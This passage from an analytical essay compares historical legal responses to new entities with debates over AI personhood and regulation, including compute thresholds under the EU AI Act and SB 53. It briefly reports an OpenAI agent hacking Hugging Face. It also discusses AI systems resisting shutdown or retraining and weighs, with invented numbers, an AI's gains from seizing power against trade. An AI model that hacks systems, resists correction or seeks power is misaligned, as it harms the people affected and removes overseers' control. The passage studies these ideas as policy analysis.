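| Brain death (US) | First heart transplant, December 1967 | Kansas statute, 1970 | Under 3 years | Doctors, then a legislature | "Death", tested by brain function | Two separate definitions, 1970 | In force, revision paused |
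| Recombinant DNA (US) | New Hampshire conference, June 1973 | NIH guidelines, June 1976 | 3 years | Scientists, then a funder | Source animal's closeness to humans | No power over companies | Relaxed from 1978 |
| Embryos (Britain) | First IVF birth, July 1978 | Act of November 1990 | 12 years | Legislature | 14 days | Cloned embryos, 2001 | Limit in force, definition replaced |
| Whanganui River | Settlement, August 2014 | Act of March 2017 | 2 years 7 months | Iwi and legislature | Legal person | None yet | In force |
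| Ganges and Yamuna | Officials ignore a court order of December 2016 | Judgment, March 2017 | 3 months | Court | Idol and infant | Stay, July 2017 | Suspended |
| Computer-generated works (Britain) | None clear (white paper, 1986) | Act of 1988 | About 2 years | Legislature | Film producer's "arrangements" | Conflict with the originality test | Government proposes removal |
| Software-run companies (US) | None clear (Bayern's article, 2014) | Wyoming DAO statute, July 2021 | 7 years | Legislature | Limited liability company | Large DAOs stay away | New form for DAOs, AI-run companies only in draft |
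| AI personhood (US) | None clear (Idaho bill, February 2022) | Idaho statute, March 2022 | Under 2 months | Legislature | "Person" | First bill excluded human beings | Laws in four states |

These intervals are less exact than they look. The interval for brain death could be eleven years, counting from 1959, when French neurologists described the condition. The Whanganui iwi first claimed the riverbed in court in 1938, 79 years before the Act. The embryo interval could also start earlier. Bennett Moses (2007), in *Why Have a Theory of Law and Technological Change?*, notes that the first lawsuit over harm to an embryo arose from events in 1973, five years before Louise Brown was born.

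### Four patterns, tested case by case

The cases suggest four generalisations. A practical deadline forces a legal decision before there is a theory of what the new entity is. The decision places the entity in an existing legal category. The definition used then fails to fit the next technical variant, and the entity keeps its legal status after the reasons for it have changed.

| Case | Deadline | Borrowed category | Fails on next variant | Outlasts its reasons |
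|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate rights | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Brain death | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Recombinant DNA | Yes | No | No | No |
| Embryos | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rivers | Ganges only | Yes | No | Too early |
| Computer-generated works | No | Yes | Yes | So far |
| Software-run companies | Partly | Yes | No | Too early |
| AI personhood | No | Yes | Too early | Too early |

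Only some of the cases had a deadline. Judges had a tax bill to rule on, surgeons had donors on ventilators, biologists had stopped their own experiments and wanted to resume them, and the CFTC needed a defendant it could sue. But nobody was waiting for a decision when Parliament wrote its copyright rule, and the sponsor of Idaho's law said that none of the things it was meant to prevent was happening in Idaho. Britain's 1990 Act had no deadline either, though its emergency Act of 2001 did.

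Laws made without a deadline seem to be used less, perhaps because nobody needed them yet. British courts have hardly applied the copyright rule, few large DAOs registered under Wyoming's first statute, and for 26 years no scientist could have broken the 14-day limit. The Whanganui Act is an exception, since it changed river management from the start.

**Borrowing.** *AI as Legal Persons* (Novelli, Floridi and Sartor) retells a parable that the jurist Gustav Schwarz published in 1908. Some ancient philosophers wake from a long sleep, see a streetcar, assume a horse is pulling it, and argue about whether the horse is invisible, fictitious or late. In six of the eight cases, lawmakers likewise understood the new entity through a category they already knew.

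A borrowed category can have consequences that nobody chose. In *Recurring Dilemmas*, Bennett Moses (2007) describes an Illinois case in which the owner of a farm animal sued a railway. The court classed the railway line as a public thoroughfare, which helped the company argue that it had no duty to fence the line. A later decision classed railway lines the opposite way, and the railway won that case too.

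The NIH and the Warnock committee wrote rules about what scientists could do, so they did not first have to decide whether a recombinant bacterium or an embryo belonged in an older category.

The failure of definitions on new technical variants is the weakest of the four patterns. It fits the British definition of an embryo, which failed on cloning, and the British copyright rule for computer-generated works. That rule treats whoever made the "arrangements" for a work as its author, and with generative AI that person is hard to identify. Most of the other definitions failed on things that already existed. Chakrabarty had made his oil-eating bacterium before the NIH wrote guidelines that did not cover it. Large DAOs were running before Wyoming passed a statute that didn't suit them. Idaho's first bill denied personhood to animals, a category that includes human beings.

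Bennett Moses distinguishes two kinds of "open texture" in legal language. H.L.A. Hart used the phrase for words with a clear core and a vague edge. A ban on vehicles in a park plainly covers cars but may not cover roller skates, and a careful drafter can settle the point in advance. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann used it for a problem drafters cannot fix, since the world may always produce something no definition anticipated. Idaho's mistake was an ordinary drafting error. The cloned embryo was closer to Waismann's problem, although the US Congress had named cloning in its own definition before the news about Dolly.

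Brain death fits only partly. New ways of retrieving organs have strained the older, circulatory half of the definition, but Shewmon's long-surviving patients were new evidence rather than a new technique. Bennett Moses argues that a new technique usually raises doubts about whether something belongs in a category, while new science can change how useful the category is. The latter is a good description of what happened to "death of the entire brain".

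Several of these rules outlasted the reasons given for them. Corporate rights outlasted Field's theory of the corporation, and brain death has outlasted two justifications. The copyright rule outlasted the need to encourage investment in expensive computer output, though the rule may not last much longer. The 14-day limit is only a partial example. Scientists can now grow embryos for that long, but the limit's main justification still holds, because it is a clear line that an inspector can check.

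The NIH, by contrast, soon relaxed its rules, and nobody stood to lose a right when it did. Few people will fight to keep a laboratory safety requirement such as an airlock, whereas a corporation or a transplant programme has something to defend if a legislature reconsiders the law.

### Declarations with and without institutions

The Whanganui River's legal personhood came with guardians and a fund, and it has lasted. The Ganges was made a legal person without any funding, and India's Supreme Court soon suspended that status. Embryo rulings turned out better in Britain, which had a regulator, than in Alabama, which had none. The robot Sophia's citizenship came with no supporting institution or money and has had no visible effect.

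*Santa Clara* is a large exception to the apparent pattern that bare declarations achieve nothing. The rule had no agency, budget or written reasons behind it, but it lasted because railways had lawyers and a reason to keep going back to court. A legal status seems to need somebody with the means and the motive to use it. Corporations already have such people, but a legislature has to create a person or body to act for a river.

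Guardians and money may also be signs of agreement rather than causes of success. The New Zealand government and the iwi settled before Parliament voted, so the Act might have lasted with a much smaller fund. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need to compare rivers that have only money with rivers that have only personhood, preferably after similar negotiations.

### Two laws that came late

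Law came early in all eight cases, so they cannot show whether early laws go wrong more often than late ones. Two American examples of late law allow a limited comparison.

More than 30,000 Americans a year were already dying on the roads in the early 1930s, but the first general federal safety standards for cars came from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which President Lyndon Johnson signed on 9 September 1966. The encyclopedia entry *National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966* puts public concern about rising deaths first among the Act's causes. The Act required regulators to protect the public against "unreasonable risk" of accidents caused by a car's design and of injury when accidents happened anyway. Johnson said in his signing remarks (LBJ Library, 1966) that the standards would begin with the 1968 models.

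The Act's broad wording has since covered airbags and electric cars. But decades of experience did not prevent mistakes. Regulators required that many 1974 models not start until the people in the front had fastened their seat belts, and drivers hated this so much that Congress banned the requirement the same year.

The 1966 Act wasn't late if the delay is measured from a triggering event. Ralph Nader's *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which accused carmakers of neglecting safety, came out in November 1965, ten months before Johnson signed the Act. If the book was the trigger, the United States took less time to regulate car design than Kansas took to define death in law after its own trigger.

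Privacy is a better example of delay. In May 2000 the FTC, the federal consumer protection agency, reported that far too few websites met basic privacy standards (FTC 2000). It asked Congress to require commercial sites to tell people what data they collected, give them a choice about how it was used, let them see it, and keep it secure. Congress has passed laws for particular kinds of data but still hasn't passed a general privacy law.

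Congress came closest to passing a general federal privacy law in 2022. A House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but Speaker Nancy Pelosi would not bring it to the floor because California's leaders objected that it would override parts of their state's law (Kerry 2026, *Springtime in Washington means it's time for another round*). A second bill failed in 2024. In April 2026 Republicans produced a draft that would override state laws broadly and give individuals no right to sue. By September, experts saw almost no chance of a general law that year (Quinlan 2026, *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*).

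Waiting made a federal privacy law harder to pass. About twenty states now have their own privacy laws, and Kerry argues that as more states pass them, more members of Congress will refuse to reduce their constituents' protection. This resembles the Collingridge dilemma, except that state laws, rather than a technology, have become entrenched.

In both late cases, existing law already gave some answer. An injured driver could sue for negligence without a ruling on what a car was. A surgeon in 1968, however, needed to know whether the patient on the ventilator was dead. Law may therefore tend to come early when people need to know what something is, and late when they need protection from it. Recombinant DNA does not fit this pattern, because the NIH acted to prevent harm before any had occurred.

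### What a fair sample would need

A different choice of cases can produce a very different lesson. Dickinson (2026) looks at technologies from the printing press and the elevator to ChatGPT and finds that wonder gives way to fear and then to brittle special rules, which entrench established companies. Dickinson would rely on the common law instead. But the common law of negligence left the injured workers Ogburn describes without compensation for decades.

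To find out whether early law fails more often, a researcher would have to choose cases without knowing how the law had treated them, for instance at random from a long list of new technologies and organisations. The list should include failures to legislate, and things like the electric can opener, which Bennett Moses says raises few if any legal issues. The researcher would need to define triggering events, binding rules and failures in advance, and have people who did not know the theory apply those definitions. Each law should also be judged over the same number of years, because a rule from 1886 has had far more time to fail than one from 2022.

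To show that early laws fail more often, we have to compare them with late ones. Suppose law came early for 40 new kinds of entity, and 30 of those laws needed correcting. That 75 per cent failure rate would count against acting early only if late laws failed less often. If law came late for 60 others and 45 of those laws needed correcting, the rate would again be 75 per cent, and timing would have made no difference to it.

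Borrowing occurred in six of the eight cases, but eight would be too few to estimate its true rate precisely even if they had been drawn at random. A standard 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about 35 to 97 per cent. The cases are not independent either. Justice Douglas used the example of corporations to argue for valleys, legislators in Washington copied their bill from Utah, and every country in the table has a legal system derived from England's.

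The cases can still refute sweeping claims, since one clear counterexample is enough. They show that law does not always trail technology, that courts can apply company law without agreeing on what a company is, and that a regulator can loosen strict rules quickly. They cannot show how often any of these things will happen.

### What legal scholars claim for such comparisons

In *History Lessons for a General Theory of Law and Technology*, Mandel (2007) draws three lessons from past mistakes: existing categories may not fit a new technology, decision-makers should not let their amazement at it distort their judgment, and nobody can foresee every type of dispute it will cause. Mandel is also cautious about these lessons, warning that technologies vary too much for them to be a complete guide.

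The first lesson is the most useful because it suggests what to ask when somebody proposes applying an old category to something new. *Guideline I* (2007), a blog post, gives an example from the telegraph. Two courts thought that telegraph companies' liability for garbled messages depended on whether they were common carriers, like companies that transported goods. The courts would have done better to ask why the law held carriers to a special standard, and whether those reasons applied to messages.

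Bennett Moses explains why law seems to lag even when lawmakers are not especially slow. Nobody needs railway law before there are railways, so legal problems appear only after the technology does, often among its first users. People then blame lawmakers for responding slowly and overlook the old rules that still work. A Massachusetts court, for example, had little difficulty accepting a typed name at the end of an email as a signature, because earlier courts had accepted one on a telegram.

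Bennett Moses sorts the problems that do arise into four kinds, and the eight cases include all of them. Recombinant DNA seemed to need special rules. It was uncertain which old rules applied to DAOs. Cloned embryos fell outside a rule meant to protect embryos, and ventilators made the heartbeat test of death obsolete. The same advice about timing is unlikely to suit all four kinds. A court can often resolve uncertainty in a single case, but it cannot set up a system of laboratory inspections.

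Novelli and colleagues give a reason to study precedents even if precedents predict badly. They describe the debate on AI personhood as path-dependent, meaning that earlier choices shape later ones. Optimism about the technology leads scholars to discuss broader rights than they do when they doubt it. Novelli and colleagues also think a new status is less likely because EU law now treats AI as a product, under connected rules on safety and liability. If they are right, people who cite corporations or rivers as precedents for AI are helping to shape the outcome as well as predict it.

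Their own forecast shows how quickly such predictions can become outdated. They predicted that the EU debate on AI personhood would stay largely inactive, partly because they expected no major technological shift soon. AI has since advanced much faster than they assumed.

### How AI differs from the earlier entities

Baeyaert (2025), in *Beyond Personhood*, argues that corporations and rivers are poor analogies for AI because people or institutions govern them. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, observes that a corporation's decisions can be traced to people, whereas even an AI system's creators may not understand its actions. The contrast is a little overstated, since most AI systems have a developer and an operator, though neither has to make, or even understand, a particular decision.

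AI systems can also be copied. A patient has one body and a company has one entry in a register, but a developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once. A law that gave "the system" a right or a debt would have to specify whether it belonged to the model, each running copy, or all the copies together. If one copy signed a contract, a court would have to decide whether it bound the others too. Early embryos, which can split into twins, are the nearest precedent.

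AI models also change between versions. A company's staff and a river's water change too, but the law can still identify the company by its name in a register and the river by its place on a map, because their rights do not depend on their internal makeup. If an AI system's status depended on a test of its abilities or its capacity to feel, an update could immediately change the result. Earlier proxy tests relied on fairly stable biology. Human embryos develop on much the same timetable, and patients correctly diagnosed as brain-dead do not recover. AI models have no common timetable, and developers can alter a model so that it gains or loses what a test measures.

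Finally, a language model can write its own legal brief, whereas a river needs guardians to speak for it and a company needs officers. Enslaved people and married women also argued for rights that the law denied them, and what they wrote was good evidence that the law was wrong about them. A language model's plea is much weaker evidence, because the model learned from human writing about feelings and rights. Chesterman warns against what Neil Richards and William Smart call the "android fallacy", the assumption that a machine which behaves socially must be a moral agent. A model's claim to have no interests is no more reliable, since its developer may have trained it to make that claim.

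## When to make rules for AI: the competing proposals

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, nineteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The draft classified AI systems by their intended purpose, so a program for marking exams was high-risk and a spam filter was not. A large language model can do both, among other tasks, and the draft had no obvious category for a system without a particular purpose.

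EU governments began discussing general-purpose systems before ChatGPT appeared, but negotiators settled the rules for them only at the end of 2023. The final AI Act became law in 2024 with a separate chapter on general-purpose models. Because the original categories proved inadequate for a new technique before anyone had to obey them, legislators could revise the text without taking anything away from anyone.

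Under that chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. If the model poses "systemic risk", the developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

The Act takes effect in stages:

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
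| August 2025 | Duties on developers of general-purpose models |
| August 2026 | The Commission's power to enforce those duties |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent |
| December 2027 | Most duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring |
| August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

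Legislators added the ninth ban, which the European Commission's *AI Act* page lists with the others, through an amending law they approved in June 2026. The same law postponed most of the high-risk duties by sixteen months, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and thinks the EU only gained time. This is a fair criticism of the postponement, since a company that found the duties excessive in 2026 will probably still find them excessive in 2027.

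The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). By November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

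### Counting operations

The EU decides which models pose systemic risk mainly by how much arithmetic was used to train them. The Act presumes systemic risk above 10²⁵ operations. A common rule of thumb estimates the number of operations as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a model) times the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training text. By this estimate, training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, which is just over 10²⁵.

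A threshold on training computation is a proxy test, like the 14-day limit on embryo research. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model will be before it exists, but a developer can estimate in advance how many operations training will take, and an official can check the records afterwards. The proxy becomes less reliable as developers learn to build more capable models with the same amount of computation.

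California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶ operations. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less computing power than this, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Some of these models had advanced the frontier of AI ability, so a law meant for the most capable models may miss several of them.

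When Anthropic supported SB 53, it called the training-compute threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs a starting point, and since June it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. In July, an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that reliance on the higher threshold had left the incident outside regulation (凤凰网, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

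A lower threshold would help only for a while. Suppose better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds every year. A model that needs 2 × 10²⁶ operations this year would need about 7 × 10²⁵ next year, 2 × 10²⁵ the year after, and 7 × 10²⁴ the year after that. It would fall below a 10²⁶ threshold after one year and a 10²⁵ threshold after three. At that rate, lowering the threshold tenfold gains about two years.

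David Sacks, a former AI adviser to President Trump, objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would impose costs on smaller developers and so help the richest laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared that figure with the roughly 10²⁷ operations associated with leading models. Four days later, Anthropic's disclosure showed that 10²⁷ was a poor guide to its own models. The worry about small developers is reasonable, but a legislature can address it separately, as SB 53 already does by reserving many of its duties for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

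OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another measure, perplexity, which records how badly a model predicts text. A researcher at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, thought this much better than counting operations because so much recent progress has come from using computing power more efficiently (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). But perplexity describes a model after its first stage of training. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it does not depend on the later stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code. A developer under a perplexity limit could keep improving its models at that stage.

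The EU can correct a bad proxy more easily than California can. Its threshold creates only a presumption, which a developer can try to rebut. The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, and a panel of independent scientists can alert it to such models. The Commission can change the threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object. In California, a state department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but changing the threshold takes a new law.

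### Trading with AI systems

The EU and state rules put duties on companies. Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein propose giving some rights to AI systems as a way of protecting people. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, they consider advanced systems whose goals conflict with ours. People would have reason to switch off or retrain such a system, so it would have reason to resist. If people expected resistance, they would have reason to strike first, so both sides might attack even though both would prefer peace.

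Salib and Goldstein would let such systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages. Humans and AIs would then profit from dealing with each other, and either side would lose that profit by attacking. *Consider granting AIs freedom*, an essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, contrasts this approach with AI control, which tries to stop untrustworthy systems from escaping or defeating safety measures.

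The argument depends on how the expected gains from trade compare with those from seizing power, as an invented example shows. Suppose seizing power would be worth 100 to an AI system, which has an even chance of success and gets nothing if it fails. An attempt is then worth 50 on average. If trade with people is worth 10 a year, trading is better for the system if it expects trade to last more than five years. Now suppose the system becomes so capable that people can offer it only 1 a year, and its chance of success rises to 90 per cent. Trade would then have to last more than 90 years to be the better choice.

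The rights would therefore do least to restrain the systems people have most reason to fear. A party that is better at everything can still gain from trade by concentrating on what it does best, as economists would point out, but that gain may be small compared with what it could take.

Chesterman raises a different objection, that AI systems do not need personhood to take part in commerce. Electronic agents already make contracts, which American law treats as binding on the people who use the agents. This answers anyone who wants AI personhood for convenience, but not Salib and Goldstein, because a system has nothing to lose from breaking a contract if its owner gets all the benefits.

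The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, in *Debatable AI Persons*, warns that giving AI systems the full liberty of ordinary persons, without close monitoring, would substantially increase the risk to human existence if their goals turned hostile. Morality might require accepting that risk for beings that really are persons, but the case is much weaker for beings that only might be. Schwitzgebel also considers a middle course based on California's protection of dogs, under which killing a dog can lead to jail but is a much less serious crime than murder. Salib and Goldstein's proposal is nearly the reverse, since it offers commercial rights and can leave protection from cruelty for later.

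### Refusing now, or declining to decide

In *The Rights Monster* (2026), the neuroscientist Erik Hoel and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute argue against granting AI systems any form of personhood. They argue that human beings have natural personhood because each is a lasting subject of experiences, including pain and happiness. They think the architecture of current neural networks makes consciousness unlikely, and that even if these systems were conscious, it would be the wrong kind of consciousness because they run as many copies rather than as one continuing individual.

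They also reject treating AI systems as juristic persons. They think that giving AI systems almost any right would start a slide towards a "rights monster" that leaves human beings without power. They would require that natural persons control AI systems, that the systems be registered, and that courts be able to read the systems' decisions. They want developers to build networks with as little capacity for consciousness as possible.

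Their best argument, which also favours nonpersonhood statutes, is that rights would be hard to take back from a million copies of a program. Their weakest recommendation is to design networks that are unlikely to be conscious, because engineers would need to know what makes a network conscious, and scientists disagree about that. The slide from one right to others is also hard to demonstrate, since a legislature can grant the right to sue without granting the vote.

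AI Frontiers proposes postponing any lasting decision. Its contributors oppose personhood for today's language models and think existing law can deal with the harm these models cause, perhaps through liability without fault. But they expect harder questions about agents that pursue their own goals. In the meantime, they want legislators to restrict specific things, such as marriage between people and AI systems, and voting or access to bank accounts by AI systems. A federal committee could study the rest, and narrow forms of legal status could be tested in small trials.

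Waiting leaves a legislature free to adopt any of the other proposals later. But AI systems will remain property in the meantime, and companies will build businesses on that basis. Waiting also assumes that legislators will have time to act once they know more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, doubts this in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), where he observes that AI could change beyond recognition in the several years that Congress can take to pass a law. He writes that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips, and that these are not enough.

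### A status for each purpose, or a recognised identity

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, propose asking which rights and duties it would be useful to assign to a particular system in a particular setting, rather than looking for one correct answer. This would allow what they call "sanctionability without suffrage", meaning that a court could punish an AI system that cannot vote.

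Their main example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner has died. Years later it harms somebody, and there is no owner to sue. The law could treat the agent like a ship and let a court seize its money or software. The agent would need an address, meaning a stable way for others to identify, reach and penalise it. An official register or a cryptographic identity that does not depend on any single authority could provide one.

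Leibo and colleagues' approach matches how lawmakers have usually worked. Its great weakness is that people decide what is useful, so if an AI system did have interests, people would protect them only when they found it convenient. American law similarly gave enslaved people a status fitted to a purpose, holding them responsible for crimes while denying them almost everything else. Leibo and colleagues can reply that societies negotiate their norms and can improve them, but that does little to protect anyone excluded from the negotiation.

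Alexander and colleagues object to mixing and matching. In their November 2025 paper, they distinguish persons that law creates, such as companies, from persons that it recognises, such as human beings. The second group have what the United Nations calls a legal identity, which normally begins with birth registration and ends with a death certificate. It brings basic rights, including freedom from slavery. Alexander and colleagues tentatively suggest that some future AI systems, if advanced and distinct enough, should have a legal identity rather than the fictional personhood that companies have.

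Their reason is that law should make sense as a whole. If people come to marry their companion robots, leave them money or try to free them, judges who must treat the robots as objects will make increasingly strained rulings. A legal status like a company's would solve some of these problems but create others, because a legislature can abolish a company whenever it likes. They do think treating AI as an object is adequate for the systems that existed in 2025.

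Registration would be difficult under this proposal because AI systems can be copied. If a clerk had to choose between registering the model and registering one running copy, that choice would in effect determine what counts as the system's death. A right to life would also make it harder to shut down a system that turned out to be dangerous.

### Expiry dates, triggers and trials

People who disagree about when to make rules for AI can still agree that the law should be easy to correct. Tony Rost, in The Regulatory Review, suggests two ways to amend nonpersonhood statutes, which bar AI from legal personhood. A sunset clause would end the ban after ten years unless legislators renewed it. A trigger would require a review if a body such as the US National Academies found that scientific understanding of AI's mental states had materially changed.

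Sunset clauses have a mixed record. Rost cites the PATRIOT Act. Some of its surveillance powers lapsed in 2020, but only because the two houses of Congress could not agree on a renewal. Rost also warns that a law can discourage research without forbidding it. In 1996 Congress barred a federal health agency from using its money to promote gun control. Funding for research on gun violence then fell by 96 per cent, and the shortage lasted 24 years. Like the restriction on embryo research, that law was a budget condition that would have expired if Congress had not renewed it every year, so Rost's own example gives little support for expiry dates.

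A trigger times the review better than a fixed date does, because the review starts when new evidence appears. But somebody has to commission the scientific assessment, and a legislature can hold the review and then do nothing.

A sandbox such as Delaware's could provide evidence where a committee would otherwise have to guess, provided that someone independent judges the results. Sandboxes are good at revealing ordinary faults, such as agents that misquote prices, but much worse at revealing rare disasters. If a failure happens once in a thousand company-years, there is only about a 10 per cent chance that it will occur during a two-year trial of 50 companies.

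### Octopuses, crabs and lobsters

Rost recommends a British law, the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022, as a model. The Act followed Brexit, which had removed an EU treaty provision recognising animals as sentient. The bill originally covered only vertebrates. The government asked a team led by Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, whether the evidence justified adding cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) and decapods (such as crabs and lobsters).

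Birch's team reviewed more than 300 studies against eight criteria. Three were anatomical:

- The animal has nociceptors, nerve endings that detect damage.
- It has brain regions that combine information from different senses.
- The nociceptors connect to those regions.

The others concerned behaviour and drugs:

- Painkillers or anaesthetics change how it responds to injury.
- It trades off the avoidance of harm against other things it wants.
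- It protects itself flexibly, for example by tending a wound.
- It learns to associate events with harm or reward in ways that go beyond simple habituation.
- When injured, it seeks out painkillers or anaesthetics.

Robert Elwood and colleagues in Belfast showed the trade-off in hermit crabs by giving them small electric shocks inside their shells. The crabs were less likely to leave if they preferred that kind of shell, or if the water smelled of a predator. A fixed reflex would not depend on the shell or the smell. In another experiment, octopuses that had been injected in one arm came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic.

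The reviewers had high confidence that octopuses met seven criteria, and called this very strong evidence of sentience. True crabs met five, which they called strong evidence, and they rated the evidence for lobsters one grade lower. They recommended including all decapods anyway, because scientists had studied some of them very little and a lack of studies is not evidence against sentience. The government amended the bill in November 2021 to cover both groups.

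The Act set up an Animal Sentience Committee, which can examine any UK government policy and report on whether ministers are paying "all due regard" to its effects on animals as sentient beings. The responsible minister must respond to Parliament within three months. The Act also lists the animals it covers, so Rost is mistaken in describing this as advising Parliament "rather than legislating which species qualify". The minister can add other invertebrates, such as insects, by regulation, but adding software would require a new Act.

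The committee is weak by design. It cannot stop a policy, and ministers can reject its advice as long as they reply. The Act created no offence, so restaurants could still boil lobsters alive. The government did not say until December 2025 that this was an unacceptable way to kill them, when it also promised guidance. Still, Parliament changed what officials must consider without first agreeing on what anybody must stop doing, which probably made the Act easier to pass.

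The criteria would not work well for AI. A language model has no nerve endings, so the anatomical tests do not apply, and it can pass many behavioural tests by imitating people, which a crab that gives up a good shell is not doing. The committee would suit AI better. A similar body could report on whether a government had considered the possible interests of AI systems, and a minister would have to answer in public. Unlike the animal committee, this body would need access to models inside companies.

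### What companies do without a law

Some AI companies have already acted. Anthropic, which describes the moral status of its model Claude as "deeply uncertain", announced a research programme on model welfare in April 2025. That August it let some Claude models end conversations with persistently abusive users, as a last resort. The user can immediately start another conversation, so the measure inconveniences people very little.

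In November 2025 Anthropic also promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, so the company could run a retired model again. It also promised to interview models before retiring them and record their preferences, but not to follow those preferences. Anthropic has to pay for storage, but the retired models will still exist if people later decide that they mattered morally.

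It is hard to know how much we can learn from such interviews. In April 2026 Anthropic's researchers reported finding representations inside a model that resemble emotions and affect its behavior. They cautioned that this does not show whether the model feels anything. A model's statements about itself are even weaker evidence.

Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has argued that companies should instead avoid building AI that seems conscious. Critics in Rost's account suspect that companies emphasise uncertainty about consciousness to deflect oversight. A company can profit from customers' attachment to its products, and can drop a voluntary policy that becomes expensive. Anthropic's measures are cheap, which is a good reason to adopt them early, but it also means they are not yet evidence of how the company would behave if a model's welfare conflicted with its revenue.

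### Testing the proposals against earlier cases

Each proposal on legal status can claim some of the precedents, though none can claim all of them.

| Proposal | Cases that support it | Cases that weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Private-law rights soon | Companies traded and sued for decades without an agreed theory | Salomon's unpaid creditors, and constitutional rights that followed with no reasons |
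| Firm refusal | Corporate rights that kept expanding | Hindu idols and the Whanganui River, whose rights have stayed narrow |
| No lasting decision | Embryo research in 1985, when a quick law would probably have banned useful work | US privacy law, which became harder to pass |
| A status for each purpose | The Whanganui River and the special status of embryos | The Ganges, and the treatment of enslaved people |
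| Legal identity | The ending of slavery, when law recognised people it had wrongly treated as property | Corporations and brain death, where law has worked for decades without being coherent |

The proposal for legal identity has the weakest support. Its comparison with enslaved people assumes an answer to a question about AI systems that is still open, whereas nobody needed a theory of consciousness to see that enslaved people were human beings.

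Salib and Goldstein, who would offer AI private-law rights, and Hoel and Aguirre, who would refuse them, both draw on the history of corporations. That history supports Hoel and Aguirre more as a warning about courts than as a warning about rights in general. Corporations gained their constitutional protection through a remark in court and a headnote, whereas a court or a statute defined the powers of the guardians of the idols and the river. A legislature that wanted to try Salib and Goldstein's idea could expressly state which rights it was withholding, although that list could not override the US Constitution.

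No legal precedent helps answer whether an AI system would keep a bargain to protect its property, or whether a neural network can feel. Companies respond to fines because people run them, and the river that was made a legal person cannot plan. Researchers could run experiments on the first question, at least with systems weak enough to be safe, but they have no agreed test for the second.

The cases are a better guide to how to write a rule than to which status to choose. The NIH corrected its DNA guidelines quickly, which suggests that the EU was wise to let the Commission change its compute threshold. But the NIH was loosening its rules, whereas a regulator that keeps up with improvements in AI will have to keep lowering the threshold. Anthropic says it would accept this, even though it expects a lower threshold to affect it more than most of its competitors.
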